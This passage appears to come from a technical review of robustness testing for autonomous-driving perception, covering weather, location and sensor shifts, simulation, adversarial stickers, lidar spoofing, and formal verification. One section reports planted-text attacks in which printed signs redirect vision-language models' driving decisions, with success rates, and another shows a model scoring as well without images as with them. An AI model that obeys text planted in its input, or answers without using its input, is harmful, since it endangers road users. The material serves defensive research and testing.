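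In a discussion, five test engineers most often mentioned the problem of where to set the pass mark. Wozniak, Segura and Mazo propose making the pass mark depend on the distance *d*, so that the score may change by at most ε(*d*). They try this on a second system, which finds lesions in medical scans. They allow its score to change by at most 0.01 up to a distance of 0.25, and by at most *d* beyond that. The system failed because its recall fell from 0.510 to 0.384 at a distance of 0.154.

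However, the proposed limit on lost recall jumps just past a distance of 0.25. A system may lose at most 0.01 at a distance of 0.25, but 0.26 at a distance of 0.26. A detector with a recall of 0.51 could then lose half of it and still pass. Raising the limit gradually from 0.01 would remove the jump, and requiring a minimum recall at every distance would solve the larger problem, which is that a useless detector can pass.

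### Models that answer without looking

Some developers want to use vision-language models for driving. These models take images and a written question and reply in text, for instance that the car should slow down for a cyclist. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a benchmark with 19,200 camera frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They tested 12 models on clean images, images degraded in 15 ways, and completely black images. The degradations include rain, water on the lens, crashed cameras and transmission errors. Another language model graded the answers for most of the results.

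The models' stable scores on degraded images may not show that they were robust, because OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well when the images were black. On perception questions, such as whether a given car is turning, it scored 35.37 with clean images, 35.25 with degraded ones and 36.48 with black ones. Its rPC on the degraded images was 99.7%, while people who took the same test kept only 80% of their score.

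The multiple-choice answers show the same pattern. GPT-4o answered 59.0% of the perception questions correctly with clean images and 59.5% with no images, while random guessing would give about 33%. People answered 93.3% correctly. The questions name the camera and the object's position in the image, so a model can guess what a car there is probably doing. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues took their questions, about 79% of the answers about the test car's own movement were "going straight", so they had to rebalance the answers to make this guess less often correct.

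Without an image, however, the largest Qwen2-VL model dropped from 60.0% to 23.5% on the perception questions, and Phi-3 dropped from 54.5% to 17.5%. These drops are better evidence than GPT-4o's result that a model had used the image, even though they look much worse.

The models had some ability to recognise bad images. When the question mentioned the degradation, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points in snow and 13 in darkness, and some models replied that they couldn't determine the answer, though they rarely did so unprompted. LLaVA-1.5 often identified the kind of weather correctly when asked, yet under every degradation it answered "going ahead" to questions about movement.

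All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the latest ones. The black image is still a useful control for any new model, because an rPC near 100% is little evidence of robustness if the model scores about as well on a black image. This control is less important for an ordinary detector, which should detect nothing in a black image.

### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

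The most direct support from real driving comes from Vassilev and colleagues, who drove a test vehicle and found that perception deteriorated as they expected from the simulation. They describe these tests as limited and the agreement as qualitative. Pettersen and Zhu also cite work by Hahner and colleagues in which training on purely synthetic fog helped a model interpret real foggy scenes. Synthetic fog must therefore share some features with real fog, but this doesn't establish what visibility in metres a software setting of 70% corresponds to.

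Larger studies of image classifiers disagree on whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) and found that it often carried over little or not at all. Hendrycks and colleagues replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) that gains on artificial benchmarks can carry over, for example from synthetic blur to naturally blurred photographs. The natural changes in the first study were mostly new photo collections and video frames, which have little in common with added fog. An artificial degradation is more likely to predict performance if it closely resembles the real one, so the sudden jumps in Pettersen and Zhu's rain and snow are a reason to doubt how well their tests predict performance in real weather.

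Scores on artificially degraded data could correlate strongly with performance in real bad weather even if the artificial test added no information beyond the score on clean data. In the 2023 benchmark of 3D detectors, models that were more accurate on clean data were generally also more accurate on degraded data. Such models would probably do better in real rain too, so the clean score alone might predict the ranking just as well. To show that the artificial test adds information, a team would have to compare models with similar clean scores and check whether those with better corruption scores also do better in recordings of real bad weather.

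A manufacturer has to meet a minimum recall, so it needs more than a ranking. Pettersen and Zhu call for calibrating fog intensity against visibility and rain intensity against millimetres per hour. Until a team has done this calibration for its own camera, it can use the artificial intensity at which a model fails to decide what to test next, but not to set the visibility at which the car must stop driving.

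## How is a model tested on real changes of weather, place and sensor?

To test a model on a real distribution shift, a team holds back recordings from conditions absent from the training data. It might train a pedestrian detector in Boston and test it in Singapore, train on summer drives and test on winter ones, or test with the camera mounted on a taller vehicle. The team doesn't need to check whether real fog is realistic, but as *FogDrive* (2026) points out, it can't produce real fog on demand. Light, traffic and scenery change along with the fog, and the team can record the fog's density but not control it. It also usually lacks a clear image of the same scene.

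Teams therefore plan their recordings as a grid. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes one with 25 cells. A research car drove four routes (campus, highway, residential and rural) in each of six conditions (fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light), and drove the campus route in ordinary light. The team can score a model on each cell as a slice, a part of the test data that shares a condition. Because only the campus route was recorded in ordinary light, a low score on the rural route in fog could be due to the route or the fog. The six conditions leave out combinations such as rain in the dark.

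### Training and testing on the same streets

If a car records ten images a second and the team randomly assigns 80% of them to training and 20% to testing, 96% of the test images will have at least one neighbour in the training set, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. The test then mostly measures how well the model has memorised its training images. Assigning all the images from a drive to the same set solves this problem, but the same streets can still appear in both sets because different drives pass along them.

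In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured how much models benefit from training near the test locations. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark for end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path. In its standard split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the benchmark's four cities into separate regions for training and testing, which cut that share to 0.2%. They then trained a version of each model on each split and compared the two on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The score is out of 100 and drops when the planned path leaves the road, comes too close to something or makes little progress. The scores for DiffusionDrive and LTF are averages of three training runs.

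| Model | Standard split | Separate regions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (camera and lidar) | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
| LTF (camera) | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (camera) | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, so the drop in its score shows roughly how much the two training sets differ in other ways. DiffusionDrive's score fell by 6.9 points where a training drive in the standard split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and by only 0.7 elsewhere. After training on the standard split, DiffusionDrive also located lane centre lines in its predicted maps slightly better where no camera could see them than where one could.

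Scoring each version on its own test set would have hidden much of this. LTF's loss shrinks to 0.3 points under that method because the two test sets are not equally hard.

The effect is larger for models that only draw the map. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), the average precision of MapTRv2, which finds lane boundaries and crossings in camera images, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes when training and test areas no longer overlapped. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) instead kept the original nuScenes split and sorted its validation scenes by overlap with the training area. For a region of 100 by 50 metres, its model scored 90.1 inside the training area and 39.3 outside. Pedestrian detectors probably gain less from familiar streets, because pedestrians move. SparseDrive, which both draws the map and detects objects, lost 59% of its mapping accuracy and 22% of its object detection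 accuracy on Poh and colleagues' separated nuScenes test.

*Driving on Memory* (2026) disputes that memory explains driving scores. It reports that removing Pittsburgh from the training data did not lower DrivoR's score on a benchmark that includes some scenes re-rendered from positions off the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on purely recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and LTF, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one elsewhere. Ego-MLP also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so recognising places does not explain the whole drop. The two experiments used different models and different images, so both results can be right. Until someone settles the matter, a manufacturer that wants to launch in a new city should keep that city out of the training data.

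### Fog, night, rain and snow

The best way to test a model on real weather is to drive each route twice. For the dataset in *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove routes in Switzerland in fog, rain, snow or darkness, drove exactly the same routes again on a clear day, and matched the images by GPS. They chose images at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, and no place appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

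Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. For each condition they calculated the loss relative to clear BDD100K test images:

drop = max(0, (*P*_clear − *P*_weather) / *P*_clear)

Here *P* is average precision. These are the results for YOLO11m, which was the most accurate in clear weather:

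| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| People | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% |
| Buses | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% |
| Trucks | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% |
| Average of the four classes | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |

The average is misleading both in fog and at night. In fog, the detector got worse at finding people, but the average shows no loss because the scores for buses and trucks rose, and the fog set contains only 23 buses. At night, the average fell by 54%. Nearly three-quarters of that drop came from buses and trucks, which make up only 79 of the 2,908 objects in the test set (57 buses and 22 trucks). For cars and people alone, the drop is 27%.

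Like relative performance under corruption, a relative drop can favor the less accurate detector. Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score across the four conditions and YOLO11m only 75%, yet YOLO11m was still more accurate in bad conditions (0.51 against 0.45). Neither the relative nor the absolute score shows whether a detector is good enough. At the reported confidence threshold, YOLO11m found 55% of people in clear daylight and 36% at night, so it would fail a 90% recall requirement even in clear weather.

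Mahin and colleagues' design changes the country and the camera as well as the weather, although they describe it as isolating the weather's effect. BDD100K comes from the United States, and ACDC's camera was in front of the windscreen at night but behind it in fog, rain and snow. Labelling ACDC's clear-weather images and scoring the detectors on them would have separated most of these effects from that of the weather.

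ACDC covers each condition separately. MUSES, a later Swiss dataset of 2,500 labelled images, also includes fog, rain and snow at night. It has data from lidar, radar and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness, as well as an ordinary camera. In *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024), a model that outlines objects and surfaces scored 49.4 by day and 39.4 at night with the ordinary camera alone. With all four sensors it scored 54.1 and 49.7, so the gap shrank from 10 points to about 4. A camera-only test can therefore overstate how much darkness impairs a vehicle with more sensors.

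### Another city or country

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive only on Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The average error of the planned path rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore, and the collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. *RoCA* (2025) also reports results for SparseDrive transferred from Boston to Singapore, but its error in Singapore was 0.544 metres, lower than the first paper's error in Boston. The two papers evidently trained or scored the model differently, so a manufacturer can't rely on published figures for how much performance normally drops between cities and needs to measure its own baseline.

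Street layout seems to transfer worse than the appearance of objects. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained a vision-language model on 200,000 samples from China and tested it in Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and elsewhere. The model still described scenes well, but the quality of its geometry estimates varied more between regions. Driving on the other side of the road is only part of the difference. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which tests driving decisions rather than perception, found that mirroring the map of Singapore so that traffic kept to the familiar side helped only modestly. Lane widths, junctions, road geometry and traffic density also differed, so a single entry for "left-hand traffic" is not enough in a test grid.

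### A different camera or lidar

Manufacturers like to use one perception model in several vehicles, but a pedestrian appears at a different size and position in the image when the camera is mounted higher or angled differently. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) trained detectors on one camera set-up and tested them on another. Their average precision was 19.6% lower on average than that of detectors trained on the test set-up. Both groups were tested on the same set-up, so the loss can't be due to that set-up being worse. BEVFormer, the most robust model, lost 7.2%.

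*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) rendered the same driving scenes for many camera arrangements and found that a measure of the distance between two arrangements correlated strongly with the loss in performance. A team could use such a measure to decide which vehicle variants to test first.

Changing a lidar's position alters which parts of the road it covers and how densely the points fall. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) tested models on this change by asking teams to detect objects from mounting positions not used in training. According to *GBlobs* (2025), an entry in the contest, the organisers released data from four positions and kept the test positions and labels secret, so nobody could tune a model to them. These camera and lidar experiments all used simulated scenes. On a real road, no team can repeat exactly the same traffic for every mounting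 position.

### When the labels are wrong

Bad weather hides objects from the people who label the images as well as from the model. Suppose a set of foggy images contains 100 pedestrians and the labellers see 80 of them. A detector finds 72 of these 80 and four of the other 20. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 76%, and the four people that only the detector found count as false alarms.

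Brödermann and colleagues had labellers work first from the camera image alone, then correct the labels using lidar, the event camera, neighbouring frames and a clear-weather recording of the same place. The corrected labels contained about one and a half times as many objects. The same model scored 58.0 against the first labels and 46.9 against the corrected ones. Lidar offered limited help in fog, where 22.3% of the labelled objects returned no lidar points and 43.4% fewer than ten. Labelling took 4.6 hours per image.

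A clear-weather recording of the same road shows where the kerb runs under the snow, but not where pedestrians were in the snowy recording. Paired recordings therefore improve labels for lanes much more than for people.

Missing labels also distort results for other sensors. *DinoRADE* (2026), which presents a detector that combines radar and camera, estimates that weather completely blocked the camera in 4,900 of the 35,000 frames of K-Radar, a public radar dataset. It also reports correct detections that counted as errors because nobody had labelled the object. For lidar, *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) notes that people often can't distinguish points reflected by an object from those reflected by the weather.

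A climate chamber avoids much of this. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) used a chamber run by CEREMA, a French public research body, to produce fog with a visibility of 10 to 100 metres and rain of 15, 33 or 55 millimetres per hour. The team first recorded the same scene without fog or rain, then labelled the points in later recordings automatically by comparing them with the first. Because the chamber sets the visibility in metres, it could also provide the calibration that synthetic fog lacks. However, it has room for only a few staged scenes.

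### What simulation can vary

In a simulator, a tester can put the same child behind the same parked car in clear air and at three fog densities, as *FogDrive* does for about 660 scenes. The labels are exact because the simulator places every object. Bernhard (2024), in *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, writes that road recordings become repetitive as they grow and rarely contain dangerous traffic or extreme weather.

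Other tools reconstruct a scene in three dimensions from a recorded drive, so testers can view it from a position the car never occupied. Reconstruction takes one to two hours per scene for the re-rendered version of NAVSIM, according to Poh and colleagues. A generative world model is a neural network that produces the camera images itself, typically from earlier images and the car's next movement. It can create streets that nobody has driven or modelled, but it has no exact record of where things are. If it draws a pedestrian half a metre from the requested position, that error counts against the detector being tested.

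To measure the gap between simulation and reality, a team runs the same model on real scenes and on simulated copies of them. Similar failure rates are not enough, because the failures may occur in different scenes. For example, if the model fails in ten of 100 real runs and in ten of the 100 matching simulated runs, but only four of the failures occur in the same scenes, the simulation failed to reproduce six of the ten real failures. Comparing the real and simulated images cannot replace running the model, since in *FogDrive*'s experiments two standard measures of image similarity failed to predict how well detectors performed.

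### The PRISSMA trials

PRISSMA, a French research project that ran from April 2021 to April 2024, worked out how an approval authority might trust such tests. In *Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues start by checking the individual sensor models. For each of three cameras, they photographed printed test charts with the real camera, rendered the same charts with the simulated one, and compared lens distortion and darkening towards the corners. The project also built digital copies of a rain test bench and a foam pedestrian dummy.

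The method then moves the whole system through three stages. The team describes the real service, such as a shuttle on its route, runs the real system on a closed test site that represents this service, and then runs it in a digital copy of the site. The middle stage lets the team trace errors to their source. If the shuttle brakes for a dummy on the site but not in the digital copy, the simulation is inaccurate. If the shuttle behaves the same in both but fails in the city, the site did not represent the real service well enough.

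*Homologation tests protocols & strategy* (Regnier, Piperno and colleagues) describes the project's proofs of concept as they stood midway through. UTAC, a French vehicle testing company, planned track tests for three vehicles: a Volkswagen Golf with predictive cruise control, a Renault Zoe prototype and a Valeo delivery robot. It planned to repeat standard tests, such as a child stepping out from behind an obstruction, to see whether the vehicle reacted the same way each time, and then to vary the tests by using different dummies. It also planned to check whether the vehicle slowed down early enough to avoid emergency braking. CEREMA and LNE, the French metrology laboratory, planned physical, simulated and mixed tests, and another team worked with augmented reality on a test track.

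UTAC also expected developers' models to learn any published list of test scenarios, much as NAVSIM's models learned the streets. It therefore planned unfamiliar variants, such as two pedestrians crossing, one of whom stops just before the impact. The report also suggests that the approval service could give manufacturers secret, randomised scenarios at the edge of the ODD. The report was written before the first track tests, which were planned for early 2023, so it describes the method but doesn't show whether it works.

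### Replay and closed loop

NAVSIM and nuScenes replay recorded data, so both are open-loop tests that only check the planned path against the recording. SparseDrive's collision rate on nuScenes rose from 0.08% to 0.79% under Poh and colleagues' separated split, where a collision means that the planned path overlapped with recorded traffic. In a closed-loop test, the car follows its plan, so the same perception error can have a different outcome.

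The same perception error can have different consequences depending on the car's speed and whether the test is a replay or a closed loop. For example, a detector might recognise a pedestrian standing in the road only within 30 metres. If the human driver in the recording noticed her early and stopped 35 metres away, the detector misses her in every image on replay and has a recall of zero. In a closed loop at 50 km/h, the car keeps going until it is 30 metres away, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It stops 18 metres later, 12 metres short of her. At 80 km/h, the same car needs 42 metres to stop and hits her at about 47 km/h.

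Replay can also miss failures. When a car brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera's view shifts. This could make the detector lose a pedestrian and the car release the brake, but the fault would appear only in a test where braking changes the image. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* gives a similar example, in which hard turns change the effective range of roof sensors.

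That paper's tool checks requirements for the sensors and for the vehicle in the same simulated run. One sensor requirement is that the system must classify a road user correctly within a second of the lidar being able to see it. The tool searches for runs that violate both this requirement and the vehicle's requirement to avoid collisions, which separates dangerous perception errors from harmless ones. Bernhard applied a closed-loop search to pedestrian braking. The YOLOv5 detector triggered the car's brakes, and the search scored scenarios by an adjusted time to collision. The program used earlier results to choose the next scenarios, and retraining the detector on images from the critical ones made it more robust. This improvement was measured in simulation, so the team still has to stage some of the same scenes on a track to check whether it holds there.

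## How is resistance to deliberate attacks tested, and can it be proved?

Teams test a model's resistance to attacks by searching for inputs that make it fail. Finding such an input shows that the model is vulnerable, but an unsuccessful search could mean either that the model is robust or that the search was too weak. Mathematical verification can determine which is true for some models, but so far only for narrowly defined changes to individual images.

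### What the attacker can change

Testers first write a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows about the system and which hazard could follow. For cameras, *AD²* (2026) distinguishes digital attacks, which change the image data, physical attacks, which change objects in the scene, and physics-based attacks, which disturb the hardware with sound or electromagnetic waves. To change the image data, an attacker must first break into the car's electronics, and could then replace the whole image, whereas a physical attack may only require putting a sticker on a road sign.

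A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters. Without them, a black-box attacker can develop an attack on a public model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the car. A manufacturer knows its own model's parameters, so it can run the stricter white-box test. Relying on secrecy would be unwise, because anyone who buys the car can try to extract the parameters.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, combine the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. This helps with the sticker that neither the SOTIF team nor the cybersecurity team may feel responsible for, because it appears in both analyses. These are some of their ratings for vehicles at Levels 3 and 4:

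| Threat | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the model report an empty road | Medium | High |
| Someone adds manipulated images to the training data | High | High |
| Someone puts an object in front of the car that was not in the training data | Medium | High |
| Flickering lights slow down perception | Medium | Medium |
| An object with an unrealistic shape causes a wrong manoeuvre | Low | Medium |

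The ratings are expert judgements about a generic vehicle. A manufacturer can replace the feasibility ratings with test results for its own model. The results for production cars below suggest that feasibility differs a lot from one car to the next.

### Searching for the worst image

In a digital attack, the tester limits how much the image may change and searches for the worst change within that limit. Let *x* be the image, *y* the correct label, *f* the model and *L* a loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the label. The search is then an optimisation problem:

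maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. With ε = 8/255, every pixel's red, green and blue values may each rise or fall by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, which a person would hardly notice. An adversarial perturbation is a δ within this limit that makes the model's answer wrong.

Most white-box attacks use the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every value once, in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it, and can start again from other random points. Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst δ, because the loss can have many local peaks.

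Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted δ. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly. FGSM finds a harmful change for 150 of the 950, which leaves 800, so a developer who ran only FGSM would report 80%. PGD with many restarts finds a harmful change for 450 of the 950, which leaves 500. The robust accuracy is therefore at most 50%, because each harmful change is a demonstrated failure. It may be far lower, since a better attack might defeat some of the remaining 500 images.

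Some defences make attacks fail without making the model robust. For example, if the software rounds pixel values before the model receives them, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on such effects. With attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

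*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from the annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. One set of 60 problems deliberately includes harmful inputs that are hard to find with PGD. SuperSimple, an entry that searches with standard PGD, found none, so its result alone would have made all 60 look safe. The competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found harmful inputs in 45 of them. The gap would probably be smaller for a normally trained model, because these networks are artificial.

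Testers can catch a broken attack by raising ε. When ε is large enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, no model can classify them all correctly, so if the measured accuracy stays high, the attack isn't working properly. For a pedestrian detector, testers also have to search for each hazard separately, because the change that hides a person is usually not the one that makes the detector report a person who isn't there and causes the car to brake.

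### From pixels to signs and laser light

An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign can't control each pixel in the camera's image, because the pattern's appearance changes with distance, angle and lighting, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Researchers therefore look for patterns that work across many views, then print them and move a camera or car past them. A hiding attack makes the model miss a real sign, while an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that isn't there. The tester needs an unaltered sign for comparison, and ideally also a sign with a plain sticker of the same size, since covering part of a sign may be enough to hide it from the model.

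Because lidar times the return of its own laser pulses, light from another source can add false points or make real ones disappear. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) tested this on real vehicles that determine their position by matching lidar data to a map. All three matching algorithms it tested produced position errors above 4.2 metres, more than a typical lane width. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors instead of lasers. Its tests covered one family of spinning lidars, in clear, dry weather and at low speed, so the results may not hold on a wet motorway.

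Whether missing lidar points cause a crash depends on the rest of the vehicle. The review *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2025) traces each kind of attack through the system. If an attacker removes an object from the lidar data, the car misses it only if the lidar outweighs the other sensors in the combined result. To cause a collision, the attacker must also keep up the attack while the car is close to the object. Tests therefore have to include the software that combines the sensors and run in a closed loop. *MetAdv* (2025), a platform for such tests, includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and can run in pure simulation or with a real vehicle connected to the simulator.

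Adding sensors helps only if the attacker can't deceive them together. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in another review titled *SoK*, examined 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that most targeted a single sensor. They therefore tested, in simulation only, an attack that combines infrared light aimed at the camera with false lidar points. Both sensors reported the same phantom object, so comparing them would have confirmed it. The review lists the shortage of real-world tests as a weakness of the whole field.

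### Laboratory attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool the sign recognition of a commercial car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest check of such claims so far, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars but do not say which four of these five models they used: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

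Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, that had already worked on models other than those they were developed on. No software for the attacks was publicly available, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the inventors. Against the original laboratory models, the rebuilt versions succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, close to or above the published rates. The team then developed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

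The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph, the highest speed allowed there. An attack counted as successful if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign and when passing a speed limit sign. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised one each, which made five pairs of car and sign. The team tried six attacks on each pair and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

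| Car and sign | Unaltered sign displayed | Attacks that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 |

Both successful attacks worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against other laboratory models. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and had reportedly worked on an unnamed production car, but it failed on all four cars here.

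The average of 6.7% is a poor measure of the risk, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. For the stop sign and Car 2, two of the six attacks worked every time, and one of these had succeeded in only 18.9% of cases in its original paper. The manufacturer of Car 2 would learn more from the success rate of the best attack, which is 100%. (Wang and colleagues reported the results to all four manufacturers.)

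The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from only three runs. An attack that worked half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, and three failures rule out only success rates above about 63% with 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues argue that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its three runs all had the same outcome, but an exact calculation is possible even then. The study also used no plain stickers, so part of the effect on Car 2 may come simply from covering the sign.

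The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. It tested only four of the five candidate brands but counted the sales of all five, and it assumed that every model of a brand uses the same system. If the untested brand is Toyota, the share drops to about 19%.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars store signs they have detected. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still reacted to the sign after 60 seconds in every run, but Car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost detection for less than about three seconds, whereas Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept it until they had passed the sign's location.

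This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because a single successful detection during the approach defeats the attack. It also makes a false sign easier to plant, because one false detection is enough. Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas. Divide the approach, of length *d*, into *n* distance ranges, and let *fᵢ* be the share of camera frames in range *i* in which the attack works. With speed *v* and the time *t* that the car needs to register a sign, the success rates for the whole approach are:

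hiding = Π *fᵢ*^(*d*/(*nvt*))

appearing = 1 − Π (1 − *fᵢ*)^(*d*/(*nvt*))

If the approach allows five separate detections and the attack works in half the frames, the attack has a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of hiding a real sign and a 97% chance of planting a false one.

In a white-box test over 30 metres, RP₂ hid the stop sign in 42%, 10%, 24%, 65%, 100% and 100% of frames, from the nearest range to the farthest, an average of 57%. At 30 mph, however, the formula gives 15% with one second to register the sign and 2% with half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over three speeds and a range of registration times and got 6.6%. SIB dropped from 87% to 45% and FTE from 48% to 5%. The result depends heavily on the registration time, *t*, and the experiment with the parked cars showed only that one second is enough.

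The formulas also treat the distance ranges as independent, an assumption that has already caused problems in deriving requirements for lane detection. If the light helps the attack at one distance, it probably helps during the whole approach, so the true rate for hiding is higher than the product of the rates for each range. But at 20 frames per second, an attack that works in 90% of frames leaves an average of two clear frames each second. If the car can register a sign from two frames, the formula overstates the attacker's chances.

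Differences between the cars' models and the surrogates may contribute more to the low success rate on real cars than memory, which Wang and colleagues consider a possible major reason. Their results don't fit the memory explanation well, because the only car they fooled, Car 2, has this memory, and Car 1 resisted all six attacks without it.

A car can't use the same kind of memory for pedestrians, because people move. SMIRK's requirement of four detections in five images makes it easier to hide a person, since an attacker only has to prevent detection in two of the five. A car that remembers signs can also remember a false one, and if it brakes for that sign on a busy road, it may be hit from behind. The SIB attack that plants a stop sign succeeds in 88% of approaches by the formula in the white-box test, and in 64% on average when the researchers transferred it to six other models.

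### Text that changes the driving decision

Vision-language models can read text in the scene, and an attacker can exploit this with an ordinary printed sign. In *CHAI* (2025), GPT-4o recognised a stop sign and recommended stopping. After the researchers added a sign with their own text to a nearby road structure, GPT-4o recommended turning left. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model received six camera views of an edited street scene and had to produce a driving plan. It misread an advertisement as an instruction and turned right. In another scene, it was told to drive forward and did, despite a "Road Closed" sign.

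These individual cases don't show how often such attacks would succeed. *PhysPatch* (2025) gives success rates for a related attack, in which a printed patch is meant to make the model respond as if there were a stop sign. When the model chose among braking, accelerating, turning left, turning right and going straight, the attack succeeded in 38.5% of cases with LLaVA-v1.6-13B, 37.4% with GPT-4o and 23.3% with QVQ-Plus. The rates may be higher or lower for newer models.

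A limit on pixel changes does not help with planted text, because the attacker wants the text to be legible. A test needs both text the car should follow and text it should ignore, because a model that ignored all writing would resist every planted instruction but also drive into a closed road. The defence proposed in the 2026 paper correctly recognises the "Road Closed" sign in the paper's road example and stops the car. A manufacturer would have to write down which signs the car must obey, including temporary ones at roadworks, before it could decide which responses are errors.

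### Proving that no attack exists

An attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower limit. If software proves that no permitted change can alter the answer for 400 of the 1,000 images in the earlier example, robust accuracy is between 40% and 50%, because another 100 images withstood the attack but have not been proved robust.

The simplest method of proof is interval bound propagation. It replaces each input with the range of values it could take and calculates the range of every later value. Take a tiny network with two inputs, the brightness of two pixels, and two hidden neurons. It reports a pedestrian if its output *y* is above zero:

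*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.05

For an image with *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.3, *h*₁ is 0.5, *h*₂ is 0.1 and *y* is 0.35, so the network reports a pedestrian. Now let both pixels change by up to ε:

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| *x*₂ | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| *h*₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| *h*₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
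| *y* | 0.15 to 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.65 |

The lowest possible *y* is the lowest *h*₁ minus the highest *h*₂ minus 0.05. For ε = 0.05 this is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. Because this is above zero, no change of that size can hide the pedestrian, and the tester has proved this for infinitely many images without running the network on any of them.

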